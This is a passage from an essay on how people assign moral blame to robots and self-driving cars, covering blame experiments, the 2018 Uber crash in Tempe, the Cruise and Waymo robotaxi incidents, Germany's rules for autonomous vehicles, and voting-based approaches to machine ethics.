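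Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) proposed a broader theory in a book based on more than 80 randomised experiments on how people react to the same actions by humans and machines. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) summarises their conclusion that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This would explain why a robot gets less credit for a well-meant hesitation that leads to four deaths. But if people judged robots only by outcomes, they should also blame a robot less for losing one miner than for losing four, and Komatsu's participants did the reverse. The theory may describe an average tendency across many kinds of story without fitting this one.

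In trolley cases, saving the most lives always requires acting, while following the rule against killing always means doing nothing. This makes it hard to tell why people blame a robot for standing by. They may want it to save more lives, or they may just want it to do something.

Sundvall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 with a dilemma in which every choice is an action. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, all three people end up in the water, and the boats drift far apart. A lifeguard, human or robot, has time to reach either the two motorboaters who caused the accident or the fisherman.

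In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, Sundvall and colleagues found that people thought better of a robot when it saved one innocent fisherman than when it saved a drunken pair, even though saving the pair meant saving more lives. In the first experiment, people judged the robot, but not the human, more harshly for saving the pair. A web survey of about 19,000 people also found a preference for saving the fisherman. When the researchers made everyone in the water equally innocent or equally guilty, people instead wanted the robot to save the larger number.

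Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation. Judgments of the human and robot lifeguards differed most when the lifeguards broke that norm. Research they review on nurses also fits this conclusion. People judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human one for forcing medicine on a patient, but at least as favorably for refusing to force it. In the mine, the norm that stands out is presumably to save the four, and a robot that does nothing breaks it.

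This account explains more of the evidence than the others, but partly because it is flexible. Unless researchers specify before the experiment which norm will stand out, they can always find one afterwards that fits the results. The drowning fisherman case does at least rule out the idea that people want a machine to consider only the number of lives.

Recent evidence also suggests that people don't always judge machines more strictly than humans. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied situations in which humans and autonomous machines interact, and found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, to the same degree whether it was a human or a machine. Blaming one party more also led people to blame the other less, which is relevant to crashes where a human was supposed to be supervising the car. Perhaps the result differs from the mine case because people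 give the benefit of the doubt to a repairman who freezes before a terrible choice, but have little sympathy for anyone who breaks a clear rule, such as a driver who ignores a stop sign.

An experiment could test this by giving the robot in the mine an excuse that people understand. Its sensors might leave it unsure whether the man on the side rail could get out of the way, so it would hesitate for the same reason as the repairman. If the extra blame then disappeared, the sympathy account would gain considerable support. If it remained, people would seem to demand more of the robot even when they understand why it failed.

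## Who is blamed for the Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Investigators had the car's data, video of the driver and the company's records, so they could trace the death to particular decisions. People in experiments on blame are given only a few sentences about a robot and a fixed set of facts.

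The investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines the causes of accidents but does not assign legal fault. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### What the software detected

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation, at a place with no crosswalk.

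Uber's software dealt with an object in two steps. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The prediction depended on what objects of that class usually do and on where this one had already been. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. This is how it handled Herzberg:

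| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
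| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path, because Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

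At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*, to check whether the danger was real and to let the driver take over. It did not warn the driver when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

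When the second was over, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even if harder braking would make the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software's late recognition of Herzberg probably did much more harm than the one-second delay. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, braking immediately and as hard as these limits allowed would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. In Uber's own simulation,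 a September 2018 version of the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

The Tempe crash does not resemble a sacrificial dilemma. Unlike the cars in the Moral Machine, the Uber car had working brakes, and its software did not recognize that a person was in its path. The NTSB does not describe anyone whom braking would have endangered. No rule about whom to sacrifice would have saved Herzberg.

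### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber had made the moral choices earlier, when it decided how to build and test the car. One was how readily the car should brake. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag, another vehicle may hit it from behind, but if it waits to be certain, it may hit a pedestrian. Uber had some reason to think about the first risk. Other vehicles had struck its test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents it recorded over the previous year and a half, although the report does not attribute those collisions to unnecessary braking. But Uber's solution moved the risk onto people in front of the car and relied on the driver to protect them.

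Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and might have saved Herzberg, whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

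Uber had also weakened the remaining safeguard, human supervision. Its test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. In autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to a single driver. A new tablet had made the recording easier, and the change let the company run more cars.

Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who did review it identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on using phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

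Uber could probably have foreseen a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place. It trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the company had not designed its software to expect jaywalkers.

### The driver's part

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterwards.

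She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its records showed no activity at that point. She told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Video from the car partly supports this, because Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. But the camera made the road look darker than it was. When the police recreated the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. (The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so this is the best case.) The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

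That is more time than drivers had in most of the virtual-reality experiments. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when a self-driving car fails. Vasquez would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road, as her job required.

People are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, because their attention slips. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*, and it gets worse as the machine gets more reliable. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which makes her lapse easier to understand, though putting on a television programme goes well beyond letting her attention drift. The effect also counts against Uber, because researchers had documented it for decades in aviation and industry before the company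 put one person in charge of watching each car.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also named Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of methamphetamine in her blood. "Probable cause" is a technical term, but people who read only that finding are likely to think mainly about the driver.

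### The driver convicted and the company not charged

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The county attorney in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so he passed the case to Sheila Polk, his counterpart in Yavapai County. Polk (2019) wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. This removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County. Fortune (2019) reported that she also advised the police to investigate Vasquez further.

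Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court may reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completes her probation, according to the Arizona State Law Journal.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and ended its testing in Arizona. But no court established how much responsibility the company bore, and no one who designed the software or removed the second driver faced charges.

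### Whether there was a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine causes harm and no human seems to be fairly answerable for it. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict. Blaming them would then be unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, concluding that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine itself could fairly be held responsible.

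Part of the Tempe crash fits Matthias's description. Probably no engineer could have predicted that the software would classify this woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. But Matthias's argument applies only to harms that nobody could reasonably have guarded against. People could foresee this general kind of failure, because any developer expects unfinished software to misclassify things. Uber's engineers chose what the software would do when that happened, including the rule that made it discard the record of where an object had been. They changed that rule within nine months of the crash.

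Tempe is a poor example of a responsibility gap because, if anything, too many people could be held responsible. One team wrote the rule about forgetting, another dealt with the Volvo's brakes, managers removed the second driver, and state officials let the tests go ahead with little scrutiny. Each could argue that the others should have prevented the death. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, and it made it difficult to blame individuals for disasters in large organisations long before there were self-driving cars.

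When so many people share responsibility, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers, a human operator with limited control over a machine can absorb the blame and protect the company that built it. Vasquez fits this description only partly. She was the last safeguard in a system whose designers had removed the others, and she alone was convicted. But she also had real control, and she would probably have prevented the death if she had used it. Blaming her need not reduce Uber's responsibility.

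People may treat blame as a fixed amount, so that blaming an AI more means blaming others less. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. The more mind people saw in the AI, the more they blamed it. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. The stories weren't about cars, and because the shares had to add up to 100%, giving the AI more blame had to leave less for the others. But only the company's share fell reliably. A company might therefore benefit if the public thinks of its software as a driver that made a mistake.

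### Who gets more blame when a human and a car share the driving

Experiments on car crashes seem to give conflicting results about whether people judge the human or the machine more harshly. The study most similar to the Tempe case is *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, which Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues published in 2020. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver that steered and a second driver that could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

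In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, by steering into the pedestrian when the main driver was on a safe course. In others, both drivers made mistakes, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and his co-authors warned that the public might underreact to faulty software, and that leaving safety standards to juries could therefore go wrong.

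Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report the opposite bias. In their new experiment, 259 people in China read about a supermarket chain's vehicle that swerved to avoid a car that suddenly changed lanes, went out of control and killed a pedestrian on the pavement. Half read that a human was driving and half that the vehicle was fully automated. On a scale from 1 to 10, average blame was 5.24 for the human driver and 6.73 for the machine, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations.

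The researchers also asked two of OpenAI's language models about the story. GPT-4 gave the human 3.80 and the machine 6.72, and the older GPT-3.5 gave 5.35 and 6.38. In standard deviations, GPT-4's gap was about five times as large as people's, partly because its answers varied so little. Asking one model the same question in 117 separate chats mostly measures its consistency, not the range of opinion found among 117 people. The answers date from 2023, so they may not hold for current models.

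Neither bias appeared in the work by Meier and colleagues described earlier, where people based blame on the norm that was broken. The three studies had 628 participants in total and used stories about traffic, medicine and the military.

| Study | Who was in control | What went wrong | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, 2020 | Human and machine together | Both made a mistake | The human |
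| Chu and colleagues | Either a human or a machine | Another car forced a swerve | The machine |
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine, each independently | One or the other broke a norm | Whichever broke the norm |

The wording of the questions explains at least some of the conflict. Chu and colleagues asked one group how much to blame "the driver" and the other how much to blame the automated system *and its manufacturer*. The machine's score therefore includes a company and the human's doesn't, although the human in the story also worked for one. People may have been blaming the firm that sold a vehicle that couldn't cope with a swerve. Another of the paper's studies supports this suspicion. When asked whether the car alone was responsible, both language models tended to rate it as less responsible than a human driver, and their explanations mentioned that its developers should share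 the responsibility.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. In their book on judgments of humans and machines, Hidalgo and colleagues used stories in which a falling tree or someone running into the road caused the accident. Their American participants judged the driverless car more responsible than the human driver, even though the question named only the car.

A second difference is that nobody in those accidents had obviously done anything wrong. The sympathy that Komatsu and colleagues describe would help a driver who swerves by reflex, but people may assume that a properly designed machine would have kept control. If so, they attribute the machine's accident to a fault and the driver's to bad luck. That would fit Meier and colleagues' result, but it would also mean that people hold machines to a higher standard when the story leaves open whether there was a fault.

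The studies also differ in whom participants could compare. Chu's participants each saw one driver and could otherwise blame only the driver of the other car. Awad's participants saw a human and a machine in the same crash and could compare them. When both have failed, the human's failure may seem worse because a person should know better, or because people think of the machine as a tool that the human was there to correct. An earlier experiment by Peng Liu and Du, which Chu and colleagues reanalysed, helps to separate these explanations. In it, a human and a machine shared control of a car, but only one of them caused each crash. The machine and its manufacturer received slightly more blame than the human, 7.92 against 7.42. So shared control alone doesn't shift blame towards the human, which seems to require a mistake by both.

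Vasquez and the car both made mistakes in Tempe, and Awad's study would predict that people blame Vasquez more. The criminal case also put the blame on Vasquez, but prosecutors have to consider what they can prove and against whom, so the outcome is weak evidence of public opinion.

A civil jury gives a better comparison. In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot drove through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, which matches Awad's finding that the driver receives more blame. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay 200 million dollars in punitive damages, a sum that an experiment measuring only blame can't predict and that hardly fits the fear that juries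 would let manufacturers off lightly.

### When nobody is at the wheel

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with no one in the driver's seat, so when one crashes there is no one in Vasquez's role to blame. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

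An engineering review found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a side impact is sensible because it clears the road. As in Tempe, the software applied a general rule to a situation it had misidentified, and it did not compare one person's life with another's.

The human driver hit the pedestrian first, yet most of the public anger was directed at Cruise. This looks like the bias that Chu and colleagues found, but Cruise had also been dishonest about the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it first described the collision, and suspended its permits for driverless cars. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Because of Cruise's dishonesty, we can't tell from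 this case how severely people would have judged an honest company whose car did the same thing.

In a more recent case, a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. According to the company's model of human reactions, a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

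Waymo did make this comparison, but the calculation is the company's own. It also covers only what happens after the child appears, and assumes that the human would have been driving at the same speed. A careful driver who saw children and parked cars outside a school might already have been going 10 mph, while many drivers would have been going faster or looking at a phone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. That is a better question for judging the car's design, because quick braking can make up for only so much if the car approaches a hidden danger too fast.

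### How much safer a car has to be

If people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same crash, they may also reject a self-driving car that is only as safe as a human driver. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu reported in 2019 that people in China would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as cars driven by humans.

This seemingly extreme demand follows partly from what people believe about their own driving. The American drivers mentioned earlier, who expected two-thirds of crashes to disappear if everyone drove like them, believe that they crash a third as often as average. By that estimate, a self-driving car three times as safe as average would only match them, so they would gain no safety by switching. Azim Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in 2021 that people demand very safe cars partly because they overrate their own driving. The demand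 therefore rests on a mistake, but it may not be a prejudice against machines.

Chu and colleagues suggest other reasons that could justify a stricter standard. People may reasonably distrust a new technology, expect more of it than of a tired human, or use blame to push manufacturers to improve. Blame can lead to improvements only if it falls on somebody who can change the design, and neither Vasquez nor "the car" could do that.

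Pressure on Uber led to changes. The company stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time and removed the one-second delay. The law changed less. Uber had broken no federal safety standard by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, because none required such a system. In late 2019, the NTSB found that Arizona still had no process for reviewing the safety of a company's plans before letting it test. Federal guidance only invited companies to submit safety assessments. The NTSB wanted the federal regulator to require these assessments and evaluate them.

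Strict safety demands can also lead to more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled what would happen if self-driving cars went on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than once they were almost perfect. In most of their scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. They assumed that people would buy the cars and keep buying them after well-publicised deaths. The research on blame gives some reason to doubt that.

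Their argument concerns cars that are already safer than human drivers, and Uber's test car had not met that standard. Uber also did not have to choose between testing its software and keeping the Volvo's emergency braking. By December 2018, its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should control the brakes, and both braking systems ran together.

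## Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents and the weight of public opinion

A government that licenses self-driving cars has to decide in advance what the cars may do in a crash. Germany did this early and in unusual detail. On at least one question, the age of the victims, its rules conflict with what most people chose in the Moral Machine.

### What the ethics commission decided

In 2016 the federal transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, the head of the consumer organisations' federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017, four of which deal with dilemmas and unavoidable accidents.

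Under Rule 5, manufacturers must keep dilemmas from arising, for instance by limiting where the cars may drive or by improving their brakes. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission recognized that damage to some property, such as an oil tanker or part of a city's power grid, can injure people later. It kept the rule anyway because a simple rule that cars can already follow seemed better than a more accurate one beyond their abilities.

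In Rule 8, the commission says that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. The reason comes from German criminal law, which separates whether an act was unlawful from whether the person was culpable. A driver who kills one person to save several others has acted unlawfully, but a court may still find the driver not culpable. The court makes that judgment afterwards, about one person in one emergency, and the commission did not think it could be turned into a general instruction written in advance.

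Rule 9 has four parts:

- A car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third parts seem to contradict each other, because a car that reduces the number of injuries by hitting one person instead of three has apparently offset one against three. The Ethics Commission tries to reconcile them by arguing that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. At that point, a rule that keeps the number of victims low is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it will eventually kill. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people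 but is beforehand likely to benefit any given person. But it adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk "to every single road user in equal measure".

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a car is heading for three people and could swerve into a fourth. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 3 in 4 chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 1 in 4 chance if it swerves, so a rule that the car should swerve lowers their risk. But someone who always walks alone can only be the fourth person, who is safe if the car stays on course and dies if it swerves. Real people fall between these two cases. A night-shift worker who cycles home alone would gain less from the rule than a parent who is usually out with children.

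The commission says that one person may not be sacrificed to save several, even in an emergency, and that it is always wrong for an automated car to kill. But it adds that the answer may be different if several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. The members could not agree on this case and asked for further study.

The commission seems to separate two kinds of case. In one, a car with three people in its path swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian who was safe until then. In the other, the car will hit one of two groups whatever it does, and it steers into the smaller. The commission's rules clearly forbid the first and leave the second open. This resembles Hübner and White's distinction between people who are already involved in an impending crash and people who are not. It has the same weakness, because whether someone is "already"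 in danger depends on the point in the sequence of events from which one judges.

The commission gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead and can spare them only by driving over the cliff. A human driver could choose to die for the children, but if the software makes that choice, somebody else has decided that the passenger will die. The commission thinks this takes away the passenger's right to govern their own life, so nobody may impose a duty of self-sacrifice on passengers. But because passengers help create the risk, they must not sacrifice people who don't. These two principles give a clear answer when the car could save its passenger by mounting the pavement. The answer is less clear on the hillside, because it is hard to say whether children playing in the road count as uninvolved in creating the risk.

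### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting lives draws on a case about aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the armed forces shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One ground, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), was that the federal government had no authority to make such a law. The other was that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board violates their right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the constitution, the Basic Law. According to the legal scholar Lepsius, the court had to decide whether security may override the lives of individuals, and its answer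 was definitely not.

The reasoning about dignity draws heavily on Kant, who held that people must never be treated merely as a means. The passengers are already victims of the hijackers. If the state kills them to protect people on the ground, it uses their deaths as a means of saving others. The number of people on the ground makes no difference, because dignity is inviolable under the Basic Law and German courts therefore do not weigh it against other goods.

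The court held that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however long that person has left to live. It therefore rejected the argument, made by defenders of the law, that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The ruling also matters for cars, because people often argue for sparing a child instead of an elderly man on the grounds that the child has more years ahead. A court that refuses to give less protection to someone with minutes to live is unlikely to give less to someone with ten years.

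The Ethics Commission acknowledges that lawyers and philosophers dispute the ruling but says that lawmakers should observe it. It also accepts that a soldier who shoots down an airliner knows which people will die, while a car's programmer does not. Shooting down an airliner also almost certainly kills everyone on board, whereas a swerving car usually changes several people's chances of injury. The ruling therefore strongly supports the ban on treating some people's lives as worth less than others', but gives weaker support to a ban on counting how many people are at risk.

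### What the law says

Parliament passed the Autonomous Driving Act in 2021. The government set out the wording and its reasons in a bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The new section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car that drives itself to have an accident-avoidance system. In translation, the system must:

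- aim to avoid and reduce damage
- if it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, take account of how important each is, with the protection of human life having the highest priority
- if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, give no further weight to personal characteristics

In its summary of the Act, the Library of Congress (2021) lists age, sex, and physical and mental constitution as examples of such characteristics and traces the requirements to the commission's findings. The government argued in the Bundestag paper that any rule on dilemmas had to respect human dignity and the right to life. It chose general principles because a list of particular dilemmas would always have gaps.

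The Act does not repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims, and it does not address whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting three. The law firm CMS also notes, in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, that the law does not expressly prohibit "quantitative assessments". A manufacturer that programmed its cars to hit the smaller group whenever a collision was unavoidable would not break this section, although somebody might still challenge the programming under the constitution.

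The Act also allows a self-driving car to operate only in an area that the authorities have approved. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch the car off or clear it to make a manoeuvre, but if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state. Under a decree the government added in 2022, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside must not give those people less protection than the occupants. German lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after the Mercedes representative who had promised to put owners first.

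### Where the rules and the majority part ways

The table compares the rules with what surveys have found.

| Question | What most people favour | Commission, 2017 | Act, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| More people or fewer | Saving more | No sacrificing one for several; divided if all are already in danger | Silent |
| Young or old | The young, but many choose equality if offered it | No distinction | No distinction |
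| Men or women | Equality, if offered it | No distinction | No distinction |

There is little conflict on most of these questions. The sharpest disagreement is about age, where Moral Machine visitors spared the young about three times in four. When Awad and colleagues published the survey, they warned that policymakers who give children no special status will need a strong justification, because there will be a backlash when a self-driving car kills children to spare somebody else.

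The commission's vaccination argument does not supply that justification. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young treats people much the same over a whole lifetime. Before birth, everyone would have reason to agree to it. Only people who are already old when the rule begins lose out. Sex and social status are different, because most people do not change sex or move between being an executive and being homeless. If a rule is acceptable whenever it is in everyone's interest beforehand, an age rule has a fairly good case. The ban on distinguishing by age therefore has to rest on dignity, and someone who does not share the German court's view of dignity has been given no other reason to accept the ban.

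### Letting people vote on each crash

The opposite approach is to let public preferences decide. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, who included members of the Moral Machine team, proposed this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). They argued that since nobody has an agreed set of ethical principles to give a machine, the machine could use an approximation of what society would choose. It can't hold an election in the middle of a crash, so it has to predict how people would vote. Their method has four steps:

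1. Collect choices. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes, as visitors to the Moral Machine did.
2. Learn each voter's preferences. A statistical model gives every voter a set of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or elderly men who are spared.
3. Average the weights over all the voters, which produces a single imaginary voter.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the averaged weights and pick the one with the highest score.

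In the second step, if a voter's weights are *β* and two outcomes have the features *x* and *y*, the model says that

P(voter prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ(*β* · *x* − *β* · *y*)

where *β* · *x* means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into about 84%. The researchers also proved that, under this model, a large family of voting rules would all choose the same outcome as the averaged voter. The car therefore needs only a quick calculation, and nobody has to argue about which voting rule is best. They built the system from the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, and presented it as a first step.

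Averaging voters' weights can, oddly, produce a choice that most of them oppose. Suppose a car can spare either one child or two elderly people, and there are three voters. The first gives a child a weight of 6 and an elderly person a weight of 1, and so prefers to spare the child (6 against a total of 2 for the two elderly people). The other two voters give everyone a weight of 1, and so prefer to spare the two elderly people (2 against 1). The average weights are about 2.67 for a child and 1 for an elderly person, so the car spares the child by 2.67 to 2, against the preference of two of the three voters.

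The first voter's weights, like the values of life in the driving experiments, reflect how consistently she answers. They don't measure how much she cares, which might seem a fair reason for her to count for more. Unless the programmer rescales the weights first, the system gives more power to people who answer more consistently.

In Germany, a car that used these weights would break the law as soon as age or sex affected its choice. A programmer could remove those features and let the public decide the rest, such as how much weight to give the number of people at risk. The system would then fill gaps in the law rather than replace it.

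### From what people prefer to what a car ought to do

Suppose that a perfect survey found that 75% of people want cars to spare the young. It would not follow that cars ought to spare the young. The argument needs another premise:

1. Most people prefer that cars spare the young.
2. Cars ought to do what most people prefer.
3. So cars ought to spare the young.

The survey supports only the first premise. A second survey asking whether cars should follow majority opinion would not establish the second, because anyone relying on it would again have to assume that majority opinion settles what ought to happen. David Hume made the general point in 1740, observing that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

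Most people can think of a case in which they would reject the premise that engineers must follow the majority's preference. If a majority wanted cars to hit foreigners first, hardly anyone would conclude that engineers had a duty to build such cars. Anyone who says that this preference should not count, but that a majority's preference about age should, is relying on some further principle to distinguish the two.

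Surveys can still be useful under this argument, but anyone who uses one has to give and defend a reason why people's preferences support an obligation. There are several possible reasons.

One reason to consider public opinion is feasibility, since a rule that the public rejects may never take effect. This is a good reason for a minister to read surveys, but it can only rule out options, not show which of the remaining ones is right. It also gives weight to any strong public reaction, reasonable or not, so an official who gives in to prejudice to make roads safer should at least admit to making a compromise.

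Another possible reason to give public opinion weight is that it is evidence of what is right. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter independently has a slightly better than even chance of being right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. More respondents therefore make a survey more reliable only if people tend towards the truth and don't all make the same mistake. Nobody can check this for moral questions by comparing the answers with known results, as one could for guesses about the weight of an ox. So the size of a very large sample, such as the Moral Machine's, adds almost nothing to the case that its majority is morally right.

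The democratic reply is more persuasive. It holds that people who must live together under one rule are entitled to a share in making it, whether or not the majority is right. But a survey is a poor substitute for democracy, in which citizens can hear the other side before they vote, hold somebody responsible for the result, and change it later. Most democracies also put some matters beyond an ordinary majority. Germany goes further than most, since Article 79 of the Basic Law forbids even a constitutional amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity. And elected representatives passed the Act of 2021, so anyone who says that cars should follow the public's wishes on age has to explain why answers on a website should count for more than a vote in parliament.

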